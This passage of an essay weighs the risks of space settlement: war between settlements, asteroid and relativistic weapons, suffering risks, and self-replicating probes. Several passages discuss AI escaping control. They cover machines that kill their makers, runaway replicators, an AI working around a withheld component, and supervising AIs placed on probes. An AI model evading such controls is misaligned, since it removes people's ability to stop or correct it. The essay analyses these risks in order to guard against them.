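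One view is that humanity survives only if it has living biological descendants. This fits the ordinary meaning of extinction. But descendants a million years from now might belong to a different species, and few people would call that a catastrophe if it happened gradually. The roboticist Hans Moravec went further and called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". Someone who accepts great biological change has to explain why machines that people built and taught could not also be heirs. One answer is that children normally grow up among the people they will replace, who want them to take over. An AI that killed its makers would have a much weaker claim to be their heir.

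Others care mainly about consciousness. Garrett ends his paper by warning that the continued presence of consciousness in the universe may be at stake. If machines have no experiences, they could fill the galaxy with factories and nobody would be there to have a good life. Bostrom compares such a future to a Disneyland without children. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so people who sent them out as successors would risk sending machines that experience nothing. Consciousness alone would not be enough, because a galaxy full of suffering minds could be worse than an empty one.

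A person who cares mainly about values would judge settlement by what the machines do. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that if uncontrolled AI settled space after humans died out, the result might be worse than settlement by people or their descendants. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* is more hopeful about minds that are no longer biological, arguing that they could leave human aggression behind because it came from natural selection. But it also predicts that a machine devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and spread its own aims through the universe. That competition would also be a form of selection, favouring the machines that expanded fastest, whether or not they were peaceful or kept any human values.

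How humanity died would also be evidence about the machines' values. Machines that had served people faithfully until an asteroid struck might go on doing what people had asked, including raising the embryos. If the machines had killed everyone themselves, there would be much less reason to expect them to preserve anything people cared about.

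## Conflict between settlements and replicators that escape control

Settling space could also create dangers humanity would not face if everyone stayed on Earth. Independent settlements might attack one another with weapons that could ruin a planet, and self-replicating machines might keep copying themselves after their owners wanted them to stop.

### Torres's argument that settlement leads to war

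The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, made the best-known case for the danger of war in 2018, in the journal *Futures* and in a shorter essay for Nautilus. It draws on Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher who thought that people without a government would fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. The argument runs:

1. Settlements grow apart. People on different worlds adapt to different conditions and alter their own bodies and minds. In time they become separate species with their own languages, religions and politics.
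2. They cannot trust one another. Each settlement arms itself for defence, but its neighbours cannot be sure that defence is the purpose, so they arm too.
3. No government can keep the peace. A signal takes 20.4 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed takes about 82. Police who arrive that late protect nobody.
4. Threats of retaliation do not work either. With billions of species in space, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish, and new weapons often appear before the defences against them. A settlement might therefore strike first out of fear.
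5. Settling space could therefore make the annihilation of humanity more likely.

Torres concludes that people should delay settlement as long as possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) points out that the argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Countries on Earth have no common government either, and some scholars think that democracy and trade help keep the peace between them. Torres answers that settlements might be neither democracies nor trading partners.

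Philosophical Disquisitions also argues that isolation should reduce conflict, because neighbours 200 light years apart share no resources and have little to quarrel about. This is a good answer to Hobbes's first motive, competition, but a weaker one to fear. Suppose a settlement thinks there is a chance p that its neighbour will one day destroy it, a loss of L. Striking first would certainly remove the danger but would cost C, including any retaliation. A settlement that cared only about its own average loss would strike if

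p × L > C

If a settlement would lose 100 (L) in an attack by a neighbour and 5 (C) by striking first, a 6% chance (p) of a future attack is enough to make striking first the smaller expected loss. Isolation lowers p, but even a small p may be enough when the settlement could lose everything. A neighbour with forces hidden in several places is safer from a first strike because its ability to retaliate raises C.

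### Ćirković's reply

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković hopes that digital minds would leave human aggression behind. But even a peaceful settlement might strike first if it feared an attack, and digital minds would still compete if they needed the same energy and materials.

His point about scale is better. Messages cross the Solar System in minutes or hours but take years or decades to reach nearby stars. He compares the longer delays to those of ancient empires, which understates them, because a Roman governor could usually get an answer from the capital within months. But he is right that Torres's argument is weakest for Mars, which is one of the first places anyone would settle.

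Ćirković also objects to Torres's speculation about weapons that destroy galaxies. Pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release. But a war fatal to humanity would need far less than that.

His most serious objection is that Torres's reasoning would also justify repression on Earth. People on Earth could use technology to become very different from one another too, and they would live within easy reach of their enemies. If diversity leads to war, governments ought to suppress it there as well. The parallel is incomplete, because a government on Earth can police a diverse population without making everyone alike, while Torres argues that nobody could police settlements light years apart.

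### Deudney and asteroids as weapons

Deudney's argument against space settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020) also applies within the Solar System, so it does not depend on long delays. *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (Deudney, 2023) concentrates on asteroids. To test a way of protecting Earth from impacts, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a 160-metre asteroid in 2022, slightly changing the asteroid's orbit. With better aim, the same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro called this the deflection dilemma, and argued that people were more likely to misuse the technology than to need it against a natural impact. Deudney estimates that asteroids passing near Earth could release at least ten million times as much energy as all nuclear weapons.

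A settlement on Mars could attack Earth with a large asteroid without ruining its own climate, as a country on Earth would. Settlers there would also live nearer the main asteroid belt, and might already move asteroids for mining. According to Boston Review, Deudney adds that Earth lies in a deep gravity well, so it is easier to drop something on Earth than to launch something from it. He also expects the constant threat of war to encourage despotism, because rulers could cite it to demand obedience.

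Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for charitable donors, makes a strong case that asteroids would be poor weapons. They are slow, hard to hide and usable only once, and they destroy whatever the attacker might want to capture. Even a very fast asteroid would need more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Defending is also easier than attacking, because the attacker must hit Earth and the defender only needs to make the asteroid miss.

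The less warning a defender has, the harder it must push the asteroid. To move an asteroid aside by Earth's radius R in a time t, the defender must change its speed by roughly R/t. That is 2 cm per second with ten years' warning and about 2.5 metres per second with one month's. DART changed its target's speed by less than 3 mm per second, so for an asteroid of the same size a defender would need about eight times DART's effect with ten years' warning and 900 times with one month's. Deflection is a good defence if somebody notices the attack early. It would be much less reliable if mining companies routinely moved asteroids past Earth, since an asteroid could change course at the last moment. Founders Pledge accepts that the danger could grow as people settle the Solar System, but expects anyone able to move large asteroids to have better weapons.

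The Space Review objects that Deudney never compares the dangers he describes with those of staying on Earth among thousands of nuclear warheads. The criticism is fair, although extra settlements would not protect against an enemy able to attack them all.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agrees with Deudney that uncontrolled expansion would be dangerous, but attributes the danger to the lack of a common government, which is already a problem on Earth. He proposes strengthening the United Nations or creating a world space agency, and eventually setting up a federation that deals only with what its members cannot handle alone. Deudney doubts that people can do in space what they have failed to do on Earth, where conditions are more favourable. Crawford answers that they will have to do it on Earth anyway to survive. If so, it would be safer to build the institutions before the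 settlements become independent.

### Whether distance favours attack or defence

Ćirković expects defenders to have an overwhelming advantage in interstellar conflict. An invading fleet would arrive after a very long voyage, far from its supplies, and the defenders could destroy whatever it had come to take. The invaders would do better to use one of the billions of undefended stars. This argument is convincing for conquest, but a settlement that only wanted to destroy a rival would need neither a fleet nor supplies.

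If defenders at a distance D see the launch of a weapon that travels at speed v, the light reaches them first and gives them a warning of

D/v − D/c

where c is the speed of light. The table shows a one-tonne projectile launched from ten light years away.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Flight time | Warning | Energy on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 years | 90 years | 108 megatons |
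| 50% | 20 years | 10 years | 3,300 megatons |
| 99% | 10.1 years | 37 days | 131,000 megatons |

For comparison, Founders Pledge puts the combined yield of all nuclear weapons since 1945 at 13,000 megatons and the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs at 100 million megatons. Projectiles with a total mass of about 760 tonnes, travelling at 99% of light speed, would carry as much energy as that impact. A complete Dyson swarm would collect this energy in roughly a thousandth of a second, though launching the projectiles would take much longer.

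Distance therefore protects a settlement well against invaders and slow weapons, but poorly against very fast ones. A beam of light would give no warning, which is one reason Founders Pledge considers beam weapons more useful than asteroids. Small habitats, unlike planets, can dodge by changing their orbits unpredictably while the weapon is on its way.

The launch of a very fast projectile would probably be bright enough to show where it came from. That weakens Torres's claim that victims would not know whom to punish, but an attacker could still hide its identity by sending self-replicating probes to build the launcher at an uninhabited star.

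### Settlers run by AI

Torres's first step assumes that settlers change in ways that nobody controls. But AI settlers could start as exact copies and keep checking that their aims had stayed the same. This would prevent war only if they all wanted the same result. Two identical AIs that each wanted as much energy as possible for itself would be rivals. An AI that learned from experience might also come to differ from the other copies, while one that could not learn would have trouble with unfamiliar conditions.

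AI settlers might instead try to prove their intentions by letting rivals read their programs, but a rival could not tell from a distance whether the program it read was in control, or whether a second one was running a weapons factory nearby. The supervising AI that Forethought proposes to put on every probe could check on the spot. It would have to be able to stop an attack by itself, since a report from ten light years away would take ten years to arrive. The settlers would find it easiest to agree on such supervisors before departure, when they could still inspect one another's ships.

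Ellery describes first meetings between civilisations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If they meet only once and know nothing about each other, each side's best choice is to destroy the other. Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile, because each side can punish cheating later. Settlers from the same planet would know far more about each other than strangers would. An exchange of messages across ten light years takes 20 years, but AIs that lasted thousands of years could still have hundreds of exchanges.

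Shared aims and on-site inspection could therefore remove much of the danger that Torres describes. But they would also make the settlements less independent and increase the chance that one flaw would affect them all.

### Whether suffering would spread

Settlement could also spread suffering without any war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* warns that a settled universe might contain vastly more minds than have ever existed, so anything that went wrong would affect far more minds. If the population reached a trillion and 1% lived in misery, ten billion people would be suffering, more than are alive today.

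*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, from the same organisation, starts its list of dangers with the suffering of wild animals. People who made other planets habitable could fill them with ecosystems in which most animals die young. Torres adds that someone might run computer simulations containing billions of suffering minds. Ćirković replies that this leaves out the happy minds that other simulations could contain, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth whatever people do. His first reply works only for those who think happiness in some minds can make up for agony in others, and his second does not justify creating more suffering elsewhere.

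*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that nearly all the expected good or harm in humanity's future lies in scenarios where it settles space. This explains why the decision whether to settle matters so much, but not which choice is better. Peppiatt's *The Case Against the Stars* concludes that people should not begin irreversible settlement now. Machines settling space without people would have no need to spread wildlife, but they could build enormous computers for simulated minds.

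### How copying errors could lead to evolution

Self-replicating probes may be the clearest example of irreversible settlement, because nobody could easily recall them once they had spread. People could lose control of replicators in several ways:

- A machine might make a faulty copy that did something harmful.
- Selection might favour machines that copied themselves faster and ignored their original purpose.
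- Someone might deliberately build or reprogram replicators to do harm.

Most faulty copies would not work. For replicators to evolve, a change has to be in the description they pass on. A robot with a bent shaft would not pass on the bend, because it builds copies from its plans rather than from its own shape. A machine with a changed description must also still make working copies, and the change must help it multiply faster or last longer than the others.

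Suppose one machine in a million loses the instruction to test its parts, and its descendants double in number every eight months while the other machines double every year. The ratio of its descendants to the other machines grows by a factor of 2^(0.5t) in t years, so the two groups are equal in number after about 40 years. If machines built without the tests soon break, the faulty line dies out instead.

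Engineers can make inherited copying errors extremely rare. If copying the 272 billion bits that describe NASA's 1980 factory changed one bit in a trillion, about 24% of copies would contain an error. A machine could calculate a 256-bit check number from the description and refuse to start any copy whose number didn't match. This check would miss about one random error in 10^77. Ellery writes that Sagan and Newman feared probes could turn the galaxy into about 10^47 copies within 150 generations. Even that many copies would almost certainly contain no undetected random errors.

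This assumes that the checking equipment works, so several machines should test each copy independently. It also applies only to instructions that are meant to stay fixed. An AI that improved its own design and passed the improvements on would create hereditary variation deliberately, which seems a more likely source of evolution than accidental copying errors.

Ellery would also limit the number of generations, just as most human cells can divide only a limited number of times. If every machine carried a counter that allowed 20 doublings, one machine could have at most about a million descendants. Any machine that lost its counter would go on multiplying after the others had stopped, so selection would strongly favour this fault. The check number would therefore have to protect the counter too.

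### Whether errors would stop the probes

The biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that copying errors would end every line of self-replicating probes, which could explain why we have seen none. Machines make parts with limited accuracy, and machines built from those parts are less accurate still, until the process breaks down, which he calls an error catastrophe. He thought the best design for builders with limited resources would always break down this way, so each civilisation's probes would spread only through a small region around it.

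His argument depends heavily on the number of generations. If each generation kept 99.9% of its parent's accuracy, almost none of the original accuracy would be left after the 10,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy in hops of ten light years. After the two or three generations in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, at least 99.7% would remain.

Ellery replies that error correction can protect the instructions, and that precise measurement and calibration can protect the parts. A given kind of atom emits light of the same wavelengths everywhere, so machines could calibrate against these wavelengths instead of their parents' tools, and errors would not build up over generations. He also cites an analysis showing that probes keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail. If each probe attempts five copies before it wears out and only 30% of the copies work, it leaves an average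 of 1.5 working copies, so the number of probes still grows. Kowald would be right about probes whose accuracy fell in every generation, but it is hard to see why every possible probe should have this defect.

People should therefore not count on errors to stop runaway machines. Ellery considers Sagan and Newman's fear unwarranted because extinctions show that replication can end. This reply is weak because life as a whole has continued for more than 3.5 billion years, even though species die out.

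Hunting the runaway machines with other machines might not eliminate them either. In a simple model of predators and prey that Ellery cites, both populations rise and fall indefinitely, with a period of

T = 2π√(τ₁τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the characteristic replication times of prey and predators. If both were one year, each cycle would last about 6.3 years. In reality a small population could also die out by chance at a low point, but the model gives no reason to rely on this.

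### Limits on consuming the biosphere

The most famous fear about replicators is that microscopic ones might eat everything alive on Earth. In a 2000 paper, Robert Freitas, who worked on NASA's 1980 study, estimated that the machines would use about 100 megajoules to convert a kilogram of living matter, all of which would end up as heat. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

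A rough calculation supports his figure. Earth has about 10^15 kg of living matter, not counting water. Converting it over 20 months would release nearly 4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, more than the 2.5 watts that would be released if today's energy use doubled six times.

Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect the machines early enough for people to stop them. He recommended watching Earth from satellites with infrared sensors and preparing defences in advance. The heat limit does not guarantee safety, because people might detect the machines but have no way to destroy them. Machines that replicated more slowly would be harder to detect but would leave more time to respond.

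A small copying error could not make a lunar factory that smelts soil start consuming forests, which would need entirely different chemistry. Such a disaster would probably require deliberate design. Error checks would not prevent it, since they would preserve a harmful design as faithfully as a useful one. Engineers could make machines reject new instructions that lack their owner's digital signature, but someone could steal the owner's key or build new machines without the signature test. Whoever held the key would also have great power over the whole industry.

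### Safeguards that weaken as factories improve

NASA's 1980 study considered a simpler safeguard of keeping factories dependent on parts from Earth, so that people could stop the deliveries if the machines misbehaved. Ellery's plan to import salt would work the same way. The study also recognised that it might be hard to "unplug" machines that could repair themselves and survive on their own.

The protection that comes from replicators needing imported parts disappears as closure rises. The table shows how many more copies a 100-tonne factory could make after deliveries stopped if it and its copies shared a ten-tonne store of imported parts.

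| Closure by mass | Imported parts for each copy | Further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 10 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 100 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports |

Owners would still want to increase closure so that their factories could grow faster. A settlement meant to survive without Earth, or a factory at another star, would need full closure, so Earth could not stop it by withholding parts. Designers could keep a factory from making one essential chip, but an AI able to run a whole industry might work out how to make the chip or do without it.

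On the Moon, people could also destroy a runaway factory while it was still small. A 100-tonne factory that doubled every year would reach 3,200 tonnes after five years, so inspectors would have to find the fault early.
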